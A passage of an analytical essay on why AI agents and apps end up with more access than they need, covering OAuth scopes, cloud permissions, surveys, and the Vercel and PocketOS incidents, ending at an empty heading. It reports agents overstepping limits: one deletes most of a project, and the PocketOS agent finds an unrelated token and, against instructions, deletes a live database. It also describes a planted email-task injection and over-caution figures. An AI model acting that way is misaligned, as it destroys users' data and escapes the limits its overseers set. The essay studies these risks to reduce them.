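Reports of agents misusing files show what can happen when users choose convenience. Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 of them from public sources dated February 2024 to March 2026, mostly bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. Auto-approval contributed to 80. One user of Cursor, a coding tool, turned off its delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Among reports of confirmed harm or demonstrated attacks where the outcome was known, 40% involved damage that nobody could fully undo.

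These reports can't show how dangerous auto-approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions used it without trouble. The 80 reports are 28% of the total, close to the 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions that started with permission checks off. If that 25% held for every product in the sample, auto-approval would appear in the reports about as often as in ordinary use. But the comparison doesn't show that auto-approval is safe either, because the two figures cover different products and periods, and Zhong and colleagues counted only cases where auto-approval contributed to the problem.

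The reports also provide little evidence about who bears the loss. They concern files on the user's own machine, so many of the losses fell on the user or her employer. People are more likely to notice and report their own losses than a stranger's. In 8% of the cases where user awareness was known, the affected user never noticed the harm, typically because an attacker had quietly taken passwords or keys. Security researchers reported those cases instead.

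None of these studies varied who would bear the loss from a mistake. A direct test would give people the same agent and the same risk, and change only whether a loss came out of their own payment or someone else's. Without such a test, the claim that users are careless because others bear the risk rests mostly on economic theory and older evidence such as the cash-machine comparison.

### The objection that users misjudge rare risks

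A user can weigh a risk sensibly only if she has some idea how large it is, and she learns little about rare events from experience. If the yearly chance of disaster were 0.5%, 99% of users would get through two years without one, and at 5%, 90% still would. After two years without a disaster, a user who would lose $500,000 in one therefore can't tell whether her expected loss is $2,500 or $25,000 a year. If she gives an agent broad access because she assumes that no trouble so far means no danger, she is making a mistake that better information might correct.

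*Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson, 2018) tested this kind of judgement with real money. The researchers gave 150 online workers each a simulated bank account worth up to $5 and offered them an optional second login step. Participants knew the chance that a simulated hacker would empty the account (1%, 20% or 50%) and how much protection the extra step gave. The researchers then compared the step's value with the cost of the time it took.

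In the first round, 48% of participants made the choice that was best for them financially, rising to 58% in a second round. These are weak results for a yes-or-no decision, where guessing at random would be right half the time. But participants did respond to the risk. In the first round, 63% chose correctly when the risk was highest, compared with 33% when it was lowest.

At the lowest risk, participants erred by being too cautious. Two thirds turned on the extra login step, even though it was never worth the time there. This is evidence that people don't always neglect small risks, although agent users face a harder problem because they aren't shown the odds. Redmiles and colleagues also found that people tended to repeat their first choice, so an early misjudgement may last.

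Better risk estimates wouldn't remove the incentive problem. The developer in the worked example would skip the three-hour setup even if she knew every number exactly, because it costs $180 and saves her $125. She would do it only if she thought the yearly risk was above 0.72%, when it is really 0.5%. An alarming news story might therefore push her into the choice that is best for everyone by making her overestimate the risk.

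### Moving losses to those who can prevent them

If incentives explain why users grant too much access, the remedy is to put losses on whoever can prevent them most cheaply. Anderson and Moore describe this as a long-standing principle in legal theory. Varian applied it to attacks that use hijacked computers to flood a website with traffic. Anderson reports that Varian proposed charging the cost to the operators of the networks the traffic came from, because they could press their customers to install protective software or supply it themselves.

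The user is often the wrong person to hold liable for an agent's damage. Suppose the law made the developer liable for the full $500,000, but she could pay only $50,000. She would still bear only a tenth of the loss, and setting up narrower access would still not be worth her time. Her employer could probably pay more and could set access rules once for all its staff. A platform could spread the work over more people. If it spent a hypothetical $1 million building narrower access for 100,000 users, that would cost $10 per user, compared with $180 for each user to do it alone. But a platform that bears none of the losses has as little reason to act as the user does.

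*Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic model of who should control an agent's access to an account, finds that user control encourages users and agent developers to invest in agents. In the model, user control generally doesn't lead them to take full account of risks to third parties unless liability, certification or some form of payment makes them do so.

Assigning liability also requires working out what caused the harm. In the supply-order example, the fault could lie in a misleading page on the supplier's site, the search that retrieved it, the model that relied on it, the permission that let the agent order, or the review schedule that let the mistake repeat. Several companies may be responsible for different parts of that chain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore treats a record linking the agent's decisions to its actions as a precondition for any liability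 rule.

Protecting users from losses also creates a moral hazard, since people who expect a refund have less reason to be careful. American banking suggests this can be manageable. US rules protected even careless customers, yet US banks suffered much less cash-machine fraud than British ones, presumably because the banks could do more than their customers to prevent it.

A party that bears the losses but doesn't pay for users' time has the opposite incentive, to restrict too much. An IT department that is blamed for every leak may demand hundreds of prompts that catch very little, which is essentially Herley's complaint. Employers come closest to having both incentives, because they pay for their staff's time and bear much of the loss when an agent goes wrong at work. No party is in the same position with consumers, and a platform that had to cover their losses could still show them far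 too many prompts, limited mainly by how many they would tolerate before switching to a competitor.

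## The design explanation, part one: apps ask for too much and users can only accept or refuse

A user who reads every word of a permission screen, and who would pay for any damage herself, can still give an agent too much access. If she wants it to label her Gmail messages, for example, she has to let it send mail too. According to the design explanation, this situation is normal. Sometimes the account provider never created a narrower permission. Sometimes a narrower one exists, but the developer requested the broad one and the screen shows nothing else. In other cases, the user can refuse some permissions, but the app stops working without the full set.

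In each case, the user can only accept or refuse, and accepting, the only useful choice, grants too much access. In the strongest version of this explanation, overgranting is not the user's error at all. Warnings, training and liability for users would then do little, because developers and account providers set the options and only they can change them.

### From the "connect" button to a lasting token

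When a user connects an app through OAuth, the app sends her to the account provider's login page, where she accepts or refuses a list of scopes that the developer chose in advance. If she accepts, the provider issues an access token, which often works for about an hour, and usually a refresh token, which the app can exchange for new access tokens without asking her again. The app then keeps its access until she revokes it in her account settings or the provider ends it.

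In 2018, Google proposed letting people grant permissions one by one. Three years later, Balash, Wu and colleagues found that Dropbox, Zoom and the popular Google Workspace apps they spot-checked still used all-or-nothing screens (*Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, 2021).

The researchers also studied what happens after the user accepts. They recruited 214 Google users, whose browsers listed every outside service with access to their accounts, and 143 of them had at least one connected app beyond simple login services. The apps had held access for 285 days on average, and for nearly seven years in the longest case. A third of the 143 could not recall authorising at least one of the apps they were shown, and about half had not known that at least one could reach their account data. Some had deleted an app from their phone and assumed this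 ended its access. About four in five rarely or never reviewed the list of connected apps.

Of the same 143 people, 61% held at least one permission that they called unnecessary, which is consistent with the design explanation. But for five of the six most common permissions, more than 70% of answers were "not concerned" or "slightly concerned". Some people trusted any app that used Google's login page because they assumed Google had checked it. More detailed permission choices might therefore change less than their advocates hope, at least among people who see no reason to use them.

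Sometimes the person approving an app can't see the permissions at all. Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Permissions*, collected more than 8,000 apps for Microsoft 365, the office software used by many companies, and found both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. They also installed a Wikipedia add-in through three official channels, and only one showed any information about permissions beforehand. More is at risk there than with a personal mailbox, because while a "delegated" permission lets an app reach only what the signed-in user can reach, an "application" permission can let it open every mailbox or file in the organisation.

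### Why developers ask for more than they need

Developers can request only the scopes that exist, and many are broad. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 62 apps from Google's marketplace for workplace software and found that most requested full read and write access to a resource while needing only a small part of it. The note-taking app Notability, for instance, needs to change only certain folders or file types in Google Drive. The researchers inferred each app's needs from its description, without access to source code, so they may have missed some legitimate uses.

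Coarse scopes are not the only cause, because developers also pass over narrow scopes that exist. *The Curious Case of the PDF Converter that Likes Mozart* (2016) reviewed 100 Google Drive apps and judged that 64 requested permissions they didn't need. Google already offered a per-file permission, which could have replaced an unnecessary one in 48 of the apps. Of the 41 apps that correctly requested per-file access, 16 also requested access to everything, which made the narrow request pointless.

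Other studies found very different rates of the problem. Felt and colleagues found in 2011 that about a third of 940 Android apps requested permissions they didn't need, including some that no longer had any function. Balash and colleagues cite a figure of 90% for 150 Facebook apps in 2008. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites a study by Dimova and others that found unnecessary scopes in 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web. That rate is probably lower largely because many websites use OAuth only to log people in. All these studies count an app as excessive if it has even one unneeded permission, so they measure how many developers ask for too much, but not how much extra access they request.

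A developer has practical reasons to request more access than her app needs. If she requests read-only access today and adds a "delete" feature next year, every existing user has to go through the consent screen again, and some will ignore it or leave. She can avoid this by asking for everything at the start, when the user most wants the app to work. Asking for broad access also has few drawbacks for her, apart from the security reviews that Google requires for its most sensitive scopes. Bonné and colleagues found that phone users grant most permission requests. Over time, this leads to scope creep, in which an app's access grows with each new feature and nobody removes the permissions that old features needed.

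OAuth's fixed list of scopes suits software with a fixed job, such as a calendar app. But the developer of a general assistant must choose the scopes before any user has typed a request, and a user could ask it to read a calendar or to cancel every meeting in it. The developer therefore has to guess which scopes the agent will need, and if the guess is too low, the agent fails in front of the user.

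But agents also request access that uncertainty about the task doesn't explain. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested for their connectors (the built-in links to outside services) with the smallest set that would support every action each connector offered. They counted the API methods, or individual operations, that each set allowed.

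| Service | ChatGPT requested | ChatGPT needed | Claude requested | Claude needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 50 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Google Drive | 27 | 27 | 45 | 27 |
| Notion | 32 | 13 | 32 | 29 |
| Dropbox | 44 | 25 | not tested | not tested |

Six of the nine connectors requested more access than their features used. ChatGPT's interface described its Gmail and Calendar connectors as read-only, but their permissions allowed it to change and delete emails and events. Claude's extra access to Google Drive came from an optional scope. Plans for later features could explain these requests, since a connector that already has permission to delete doesn't need a new consent screen when a delete feature is added. The figures date from late 2025, and both companies have changed their products since.

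### Careless requests and strategic ones

Some developers ask for more access than their apps need out of carelessness, and others do it because they want the data. Two large studies of Android apps help distinguish these causes, which matters because a reminder might be enough to fix carelessness.

When Android 6.0 began to ask for permissions one at a time, Google gave developers about three years to adapt. Until developers upgraded their apps, the apps could still request every permission at installation, even on a new phone. Mayya and Viswanathan (2019), in *Delaying Informed Consent*, tracked 13,599 popular apps for 24 months to see which developers delayed upgrading. They called a permission essential if more than 75% of similar apps requested it, as navigation apps do with location. Apps that requested more non-essential permissions were slower to upgrade, while the number of essential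 permissions made no significant difference.

The researchers then checked whether the slow developers were slow to adopt every upgrade. The same apps had not delayed the previous Android upgrade, which did not change permissions. Viswanathan said in Maryland Today's *App Developers' Bad Behavior Doesn't Pay* that the researchers had expected operational reasons for the delays, not "strategic intent". These developers acted as though they expected users to refuse some requests once they could refuse them separately, and they went without newer Android features to delay giving users that choice.

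Upgrading also changed what apps requested. Mayya and Viswanathan matched 2,628 apps that upgraded with 2,628 similar ones that didn't, and estimated that upgrading led to a modest reduction of about 6% in non-essential permissions and left essential ones unchanged. The matching can't rule out every other difference between the two groups. A permission that few similar apps request also isn't necessarily non-essential, because it may serve an unusual but useful feature.

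A programme that Google began in August 2017 shows carelessness more clearly. Its software compared each app with functionally similar ones and privately warned the developer if the app requested a permission that almost none of the others did (at first under 1%, later under 3%). Developers could ignore the warning. By February 2019 Google had warned the developers of 19,215 apps, and 59% of those apps dropped at least one permission, according to *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2019), a study by Google employees.

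The 59% overstates the effect of the warnings. Among apps with equally unusual permissions whose developers never received the report, 45% also dropped a permission, so a better estimate of the effect is about 14 percentage points. That estimate is still uncertain because Google didn't assign the warnings at random. Developers removed only 20% of the permissions that Google had flagged. The rate ranged from 65% for the permission to list the accounts on a phone to 7% for the camera. But they also removed about 46,000 permissions that Google hadn't flagged, which suggests that many had never reviewed their lists. Peddinti and colleagues note that some developers include ready-made code from other companies and copy its permission requests without realising that their own app doesn't need them.

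Users see the same screen whatever the developer's motive. But a free reminder will probably have less effect on a developer who sells the data than on one who copied a list of permissions.

### The Vercel breach

The AI app involved in the breach at Vercel, the web-hosting company, was an office suite that Context.ai, a small company, released in June 2025. Its agents built documents and spreadsheets and, with permission, acted in users' other accounts. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work Google account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (19 April 2026). Vercel was not a Context.ai customer.

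The security company Trend Micro traces the attack to password-stealing malware that infected Context.ai in about February 2026. In March, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its cloud servers, hired investigators, warned one customer and shut the office suite down. The company learned only in April, after Vercel contacted it, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens, which closing an app's servers doesn't cancel.

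According to Vercel (2026), the attacker used this access to take over the employee's Google account and then the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached Vercel's internal systems. There the attacker decrypted environment variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive". Environment variables are settings that customers store alongside their websites, and they often include database passwords and keys to other services. Nobody could read back a variable marked as sensitive, and Salmon (2026) reported in *Vercel breach linked to compromised Context.ai integration* that Vercel had no evidence at the time that the attacker had read any of these.

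People who had no part in granting access bore much of the loss. Vercel told what it called a limited subset of customers to replace their exposed credentials immediately. It also warned that deleting a project or account was not enough, because a stolen password might still give access to another system. Vercel later found a small number of additional victims and closed the incident on 16 October. Context.ai's app may also have exposed hundreds of users at many other organisations.

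The two companies stress different causes. Context.ai wrote that Vercel's own settings appeared to have let an employee grant such broad permissions in the company's Google Workspace. In its bulletin, Vercel blames the compromise at Context.ai and mentions neither the "Allow All" grant nor those settings. Each company had a reason to blame the other, but the accounts are compatible. A Workspace administrator can block unfamiliar apps or require approval for them. If Vercel had done either, the employee could not have made the grant alone. Microsoft has changed its own default for handling such apps.

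The breach is weaker evidence that the employee could not have granted less access. Neither company said whether the consent screen offered a narrower option, and if it did, inattention or convenience would explain the click just as well. Nor did they explain how a token issued to an office tool led to control of a whole Google account. The next step in the breach, involving environment variables, better supports the design explanation. Customers had to find and use a setting to make a secret unreadable, and after the breach Vercel introduced what it called "stronger defaults" for these variables.

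### Asking later and letting access lapse

The simplest remedy is to request each scope when a task first needs it. A calendar agent would start with permission to read events, and would request permission to change them the first time a user asked it to move a meeting. The Model Context Protocol's guidance recommends this approach. The developer doesn't have to guess in advance which scopes the agent will need, and the user can see which task each request is for.

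But permissions that an agent collects one by one still accumulate. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this by counting, at each step of a task, the permissions an agent holds but doesn't need for that step. Suppose a task has three steps (read a file, change a setting, send a message), and each needs a different permission. An agent that receives all three permissions at the start holds two unneeded ones at every step, for a total of 6. If it receives each permission when needed and keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission expires after its step, the total is zero.

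Across 12 scripted workflows, the averages were 26, 13 and 0. These numbers follow from the rules of the simulation, which let the software know exactly what each step required. They describe an ideal that no real product can match. Yu and colleagues also ran a small language model through one simulated email task and planted an instruction to send a second message to an outsider. The message went out in all nine runs where permission to send persisted, and in none of the three where it had expired.

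For ordinary accounts, a cruder rule might provide much of the benefit. Balash and colleagues suggest revoking access after a period of disuse or asking users to renew it once a year. Their participants were much more willing to keep an app they had used recently, and 95% wanted a reminder to review their apps at least yearly. Under such a rule, someone who uses an agent only at tax time would occasionally have to reconnect it.

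### Fitting the grant to the task

A more ambitious remedy replaces the fixed scope with a permission for one task. For cases like the $100 transfer to Bob, Sharma and colleagues built PAuth, which derives the permission from the user's own sentence and lets the bank check the amount and recipient against it. In their tests, it allowed every legitimate task and blocked every adversarial call. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) points out that OAuth already has an extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that carries structured details of the actions an app is requesting. The obstacle is therefore partly adoption by account providers and apps. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also warns that dividing a request into permissions can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt could produce a broader permission than the user intended.

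Minimal-scope tools work with the scopes that exist today. MiniScope, the system that Zhu and colleagues used to check the connectors, first reads a provider's documentation to learn which scopes permit which methods. The agent then submits its plan as a list of calls, and the software solves a small optimisation problem:

> choose the scopes with the lowest total cost, such that at least one chosen scope permits each planned call

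A scope's breadth is the number of methods it allows. Choosing scopes by eye is hard because 24 of the 37 methods in Google Calendar fall under more than one scope. Zhu and colleagues had language models choose scopes. Leading commercial models of 2025 found the best answer 70% to 83% of the time, and open models 20% to 34%. MiniScope prompts the user to approve any scope she hasn't already granted and blocks calls outside the approved set. It added 1% to 6% to the running time.

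No solver can find a scope that the provider never made, so the user who wants only labels would still have to accept sending. Sometimes there is no single smallest grant. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of reading a project's details in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. One sufficient scope allows 286 methods, including some that change data. Another is read-only but allows 565 methods across 27 services. A tool that counts methods, as MiniScope does, would pick the scope that can change data, but many security teams would prefer the read-only one.

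Xu generated tasks from the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. Xu found no single smallest grant for 3.2% of the Google tasks and about 30% of the tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365. These rates may be higher or lower for real agents. In Xu's tests, six leading AI models did well at avoiding plainly oversized grants, but in 22.1% of decisions they chose one grant when another was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures. Xu proposes showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, which gives that person more to read.

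### The objection that finer choices mean more prompts

Incremental requests, expiry after each step and task-sized permissions can all require users to decide more often. If users stop reading frequent prompts, they could approve many narrow requests as carelessly as they once approved a broad one. Zhu and colleagues kept MiniScope's permissions fairly coarse for this reason. MiniScope could limit an agent to messaging one person on Slack, for example, but they feared that asking about every recipient would lead users to approve requests without reading them.

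The researchers estimated the burden by simulating three months of Gmail requests. MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. At 50 requests a day, that would be 9 to 30 prompts. Approving each method separately would have required more confirmations, about four times as many for one of the simulated users. No real people took part, so the simulation can't show whether users would have kept reading the prompts.

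The objection is much weaker when the developer narrows the request before the user sees it. If ChatGPT's Gmail connector had requested only the access its features used, the user would still have seen one screen but would have granted less access. Revoking a grant that nobody has used for a year adds a prompt only if the user comes back.

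## The design explanation, part two: why cloud experts also grant too much

Cloud experts also grant much more access than their programs use. A consumer who accepts whatever an app requests may not know any better, and may have no narrower option, but the people who run a company's cloud account manage access as part of their job and write the permissions themselves. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, they have over 20,000 separate permissions to choose from, according to *IAM Policy Autopilot* (Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), a paper by AWS staff. One likely reason they grant too much is that a cloud system immediately reports a missing permission and usually gives no sign of an excess one.

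### Roles, policies and service accounts

AWS refuses every request unless a policy allows it. A policy is a document that lists permitted actions, such as reading a file, and the resources they apply to, such as one storage folder. A developer attaches the policy to a role, an identity that a person or program takes on to do a job. Programs need identities because they often run when nobody is there to log in. Google calls a program's identity a service account.

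Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, describe a small task-management app on AWS. It has five functions (short programs that the cloud runs on demand), which create, list, fetch, update and delete tasks in one database table. The developer wrote a single policy for the whole app:

> Allow all five functions to query, scan, get, put, update and delete items in the tasks table.

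Each function needs only one of the six permissions. Together, the five functions hold 30 permissions but need only 5. An attacker who took over the function that lists tasks could therefore also delete them. The developer could prevent this by writing a separate policy for each function, but would then have five policies to maintain.

Developers can also use a wildcard, an asterisk that stands for any action or any resource. Writing "s3:*" allows every action in S3, Amazon's file storage service. An asterisk alone allows every action in every service.

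### Only missing permissions cause errors

Suppose a developer writes a program that uploads files to encrypted storage. She gives it permission to upload, but the upload fails because the storage service also has to request an encryption key on the program's behalf. That requires a permission in a different service, one that doesn't appear in her code. She can search the documentation for the missing permission or try broader ones until the error disappears. A wildcard or an administrator role will nearly always work. Once the program runs, she gets no sign that she has granted too much.

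Filieri and colleagues write that developers attach administrator policies to avoid this work and then put off narrowing them "indefinitely". Administrators also grant too much when they fix someone else's access. Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023), in *Multiview*, note that users complain when a system wrongly refuses them, but rarely when it lets them do too much. They cite *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017), which found that 38.1% of real cases introduced a security misconfiguration, often through trial and error. Online advice can make this worse. For one access problem with the Apache web server, the most popular answer on a forum was to turn off its access control completely.

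An experiment with AI-written policies shows how trial and error favours broad access. Filieri and colleagues asked a language model to write policies for ten small test apps, each in four programming languages. With a plain request, 25% of the policies let the app run. When they told the model to apply its permissions to every resource, 90% did. Many of the narrower policies failed because the model left placeholders instead of resource names, a mistake people may make less often. But anyone who judged the policies only by whether the app ran would have learned to use wildcards.

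Removing a permission later can bring the errors back. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that narrows a policy to fit the requests in an activity log. When the tool was given only the first tenth of one role's log, the new policy would have allowed just 62% of that role's requests over the whole period. Some programs create resources early and delete them much later, so a permission can look unnecessary for weeks. With half of each log, the tool's policies allowed every request from every role. An administrator who removes permissions without such a tool risks a visible outage to prevent a breach that may never happen.

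Excess access therefore builds up. *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning* (2022) calls permissions that nobody uses "dormant permissions" and notes that organisations rarely update policies to remove them. Some policies grow without anyone at the company editing them. An existing wildcard covers any new action that matches it, and AWS added 1,760 new operations in 2025. AWS also maintains ready-made policies for common jobs. In December 2021, it accidentally changed one of them to give its support service permission to read customers' files, when the policy was meant to give access only to information about those files.

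### How much access goes unused

The most direct evidence about experts comes from Amazon. D'Antoni and colleagues, most of whom worked at AWS, studied 11 real roles in four accounts that coworkers had volunteered. They compared each role's policies with three months of its activity in 2023. On average, their tool could remove 76% of the permitted actions (range 50% to 99%) without blocking anything the role had done. The sample is small and possibly unusual, and three months of logs would miss a job that runs once a year. Still, if staff at the company that designed the permission system leave this much access unused, lack of training is unlikely to be the main problem.

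Yeboah-Duako and Datta studied many more apps, but it is less certain who wrote them. They collected open-source projects with at least ten stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub and compared the code of 789 AWS apps with their policies. In 47.7% of the apps, the policy allowed more than the code appeared to need. The median number of permissions granted was 9, and the median number needed was 1. The paper also gives two averages, but a few apps with very broad wildcards raise both, so the medians are a better guide. Nearly nine in ten apps used one policy for all their functions, and 23.3% had a wildcard for actions.

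Some of these projects are probably demonstrations that never held anyone's data. The analysis also misses requests that pass through another company's code library, so it can wrongly flag a necessary permission as unnecessary. When the researchers tested their reduced policies on apps they could run, one function broke for this reason.

Ready-made policies are a large source of excess access. Filieri and colleagues found the best possible combination of AWS's 1,473 ready-made policies for their ten test apps, and it still allowed on average 51 times as many actions as the apps needed. Policies that developers write by hand can be much tighter. In a larger chatbot app, the developers' own policies allowed only 1.6 times as many actions as those from the AWS tool that the paper was testing. The tool's policies were deliberately broad, though, so the developers' policies probably exceeded what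 the app needed by more than that.

Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) found that people and programs used 1% of the permissions they held. It drew on more than 500 risk assessments, and organisations that undergo an assessment may differ from others. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) put the figure at 2%, using data from customers of the company's security products. Microsoft was selling a product for managing cloud permissions at the time.

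These percentages may overstate the problem, because an administrator role includes almost every permission. Microsoft counted over 40,000 permissions across the main cloud platforms, so an administrator who held them all and used 400 would have used 1% of them. More than half of the identities in the 2023 report had this kind of administrator access, and over 60% had used no permissions in 90 days. The figures show that administrator access is common and old accounts persist, but they give little information about how far a typical working program's access exceeds its needs.

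### What agents inherit

A coding agent that runs with a developer's rights also inherits any excess cloud access she has. Other agents run under the role of the server that hosts them, or with a key that someone saved in a file. Such keys are easy to find; Microsoft reported that 23% of the code repositories it analysed in 2023 contained exposed passwords or keys.

Permissions that a person never used may become riskier once an agent holds them. An accountant with permission to delete a database probably doesn't know she has it and has no reason to use it, but an agent that runs into an error may look for any action that gets past it. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that a person running a command knows why she is running it, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. Abdelwahab works for Railway, a cloud-hosting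 company, and was writing about an agent that had just deleted a customer's database.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then a leading model. On 24 April 2026, the agent was doing a routine job in staging, a separate copy of the system used for testing. When a set of credentials didn't match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway.

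To do so, the agent needed a token. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single request to delete a volume, which turned out to hold the live database. Railway ran the request without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups stored on the same volume. The newest backup Crane could still reach was three months old.

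The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping reconstruct records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

The agent made several mistakes, whatever its permission settings. It had been instructed not to run destructive commands unless the user requested them, and nobody had asked it to delete anything. It also went looking for a credential outside its task. When Crane asked for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. A language model's account of its own behaviour may not describe the real cause, but the agent plainly overreached.

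That overreach led to the loss of a live database because the token allowed the agent to delete the volume. With a token that could only change domains, the agent could at most have broken some web addresses. Crane writes that PocketOS didn't know the token could delete a volume, that Railway gave no warning when PocketOS created it, and that PocketOS would never have stored the token had it known.

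Crane and Railway disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one limited to a single project, and says that "the right scope existed". He also concedes that Railway's process didn't make the choice obvious and that the "path of least resistance" produced a token for the entire account. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* points out that even a project token could do anything within one environment, so a token for changing domain settings in the live system could also delete live storage. A project token might have protected other projects, but Railway offered no ordinary token for domains alone.

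The data came back within days. On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him it had been recovered, and *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that the restoration was apparently complete. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. He doesn't say which copy the data came from.

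Railway also now allows 48 hours to reverse a volume deletion that a program requests directly, as it already did for deletions made through its website. It delays deleting the backups as well. These changes would limit the damage from a similar mistake even if the token gave just as much access. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway would also make clearer what each token can access, and that this work was unfinished.

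Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) quotes a security executive who asks why anyone would give an agent such credentials without a safeguard. According to Crane, nobody at PocketOS made that decision. Someone created a token for a person's routine job, and the agent found it in a file it could read, whereas Vercel's attacker had to steal one.

### Deploying first and reviewing later

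A permission review before an agent starts work could catch a token like this one, but many organisations skip it, according to a survey by Syskit, which sells software for managing access in Microsoft 365. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Syskit surveyed 327 people responsible for Microsoft 365 at US and UK organisations with at least 500 employees. Only 43% said they had completed a thorough permissions review before deploying AI tools. Just 22% had a formal policy on what agents could access, and 9% had let an agent inherit all the permissions of whoever deployed it.

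Still, 83% of respondents said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data at any moment. Only 4% could produce a full report for an auditor within an hour, which suggests that few of them check often, though it doesn't prove that they are wrong about who has access.

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a similar result from a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 62% of whom agreed they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. When asked to pick their two main controls for AI, only a quarter chose defining what an agent may do, the least popular answer. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a security vendor, says in the article that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Security vendors benefit when companies worry about permissions, and neither survey checked respondents'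 answers against their systems.

### Attention, time or better tools?

Habituation to repeated prompts doesn't easily explain why developers grant too much cloud access. A developer writing a policy types the wildcard herself, often after an error has made her think about permissions more than usual. By Crane's account, PocketOS could have read every word on Railway's token screen without learning what the token could do. Inattention does matter for old policies, which get too little review because nothing prompts anyone to look at them.

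The incentive explanation fits the cloud evidence better, because a wildcard immediately saves the developer time.

Shen and colleagues gave 20 people, 11 of them system professionals and the rest graduate students, five real access problems to fix. Their tool listed several ways to solve each problem and showed what else each change would allow. Participants' fixes were insecure 44% of the time without the tool and 2% of the time with it. The design explanation predicts this result, since people chose safer fixes once they could see the extra access each one would allow. But the tool also cut the time needed to diagnose a problem by 62%, so the incentive explanation predicts the same improvement. Testing a version that showed the consequences without saving any time would help separate the two explanations.

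The measurements also don't show how much of the unused access was a mistake. D'Antoni and colleagues acknowledge that loose policies help developers move fast while they are still working out what an application needs. Some of the excess may not have been worth the work of removing, but judging that would require knowing how much work it takes to narrow a policy fully, which Filieri and colleagues leave to future research, and how much harm narrower policies would prevent.

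## The case for giving agents broad access

Some people who give agents broad access would defend the choice, while agreeing that an agent may never use some of its permissions. They'd argue that nobody can say in advance which permissions a long task will need, that an agent stops working when it lacks one, and that a user who clicks "allow" all day doesn't prevent much harm. They would rather set firm limits and let the agent work freely within them. If they're right, much of what researchers count as overgranting is sensible, and making broad access harder to grant would waste people's time.

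Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, gives the fullest statement of this view. Anthropic sells agents, so it gains when customers let them do more. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give its Claude models enough access to take down one of its internal services. By May such access was routine, and Anthropic writes that it made its developers more productive. Anthropic separates how likely a failure is from how much damage it could do, which engineers call the blast radius. Better training and safeguards make failures less likely, while wider access raises the possible damage. As agents become able to do the work of a person or a whole team, firms give up more by not using them, so Anthropic concludes that firms should use them and limit the damage they can do.

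Anthropic's position is roughly that people should still limit an agent's access, but should set the limits once, beforehand, and then stop approving individual steps. It writes, for example, that a company can deploy an agent far more widely if the agent can read a database but can't write to a live one.

### The cost of too little access

Under step-by-step approval, a user "can't kick off a large task and walk away", according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Suppose a developer starts a seven-hour job at 10 p.m. and the agent stops at 10:20 to ask a question. She doesn't see it until morning, so a question she could have answered in ten seconds has held up the job all night. In *DelegationBench*, a test of when agents should check with the user, Pochampally (2026) writes that asking about everything defeats the purpose of having an agent.

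The drawbacks of restricting access are easy to overlook because, unlike a deleted database, a task that someone gave up delegating leaves no record to investigate. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) partly measures them by sorting the reasons why the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped on its own. In 12% of cases it needed a missing credential or other access, and in 11% it sought approval. Some of those stops were useful, since an agent that asks for a credential is doing what the PocketOS agent should have done before it went looking for a token.

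Pochampally measured how often models were too cautious and how often they were too ready to act. Ten models and three computer-science students judged the same proposed actions in 156 short scenarios. Each model held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where most of the students would have acted, and chose to act in 20% to 59% of the cases where most would have checked first or declined. Excessive caution is therefore a problem, but nine of the ten models had a higher error rate from being too ready to act.

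### What experienced users do

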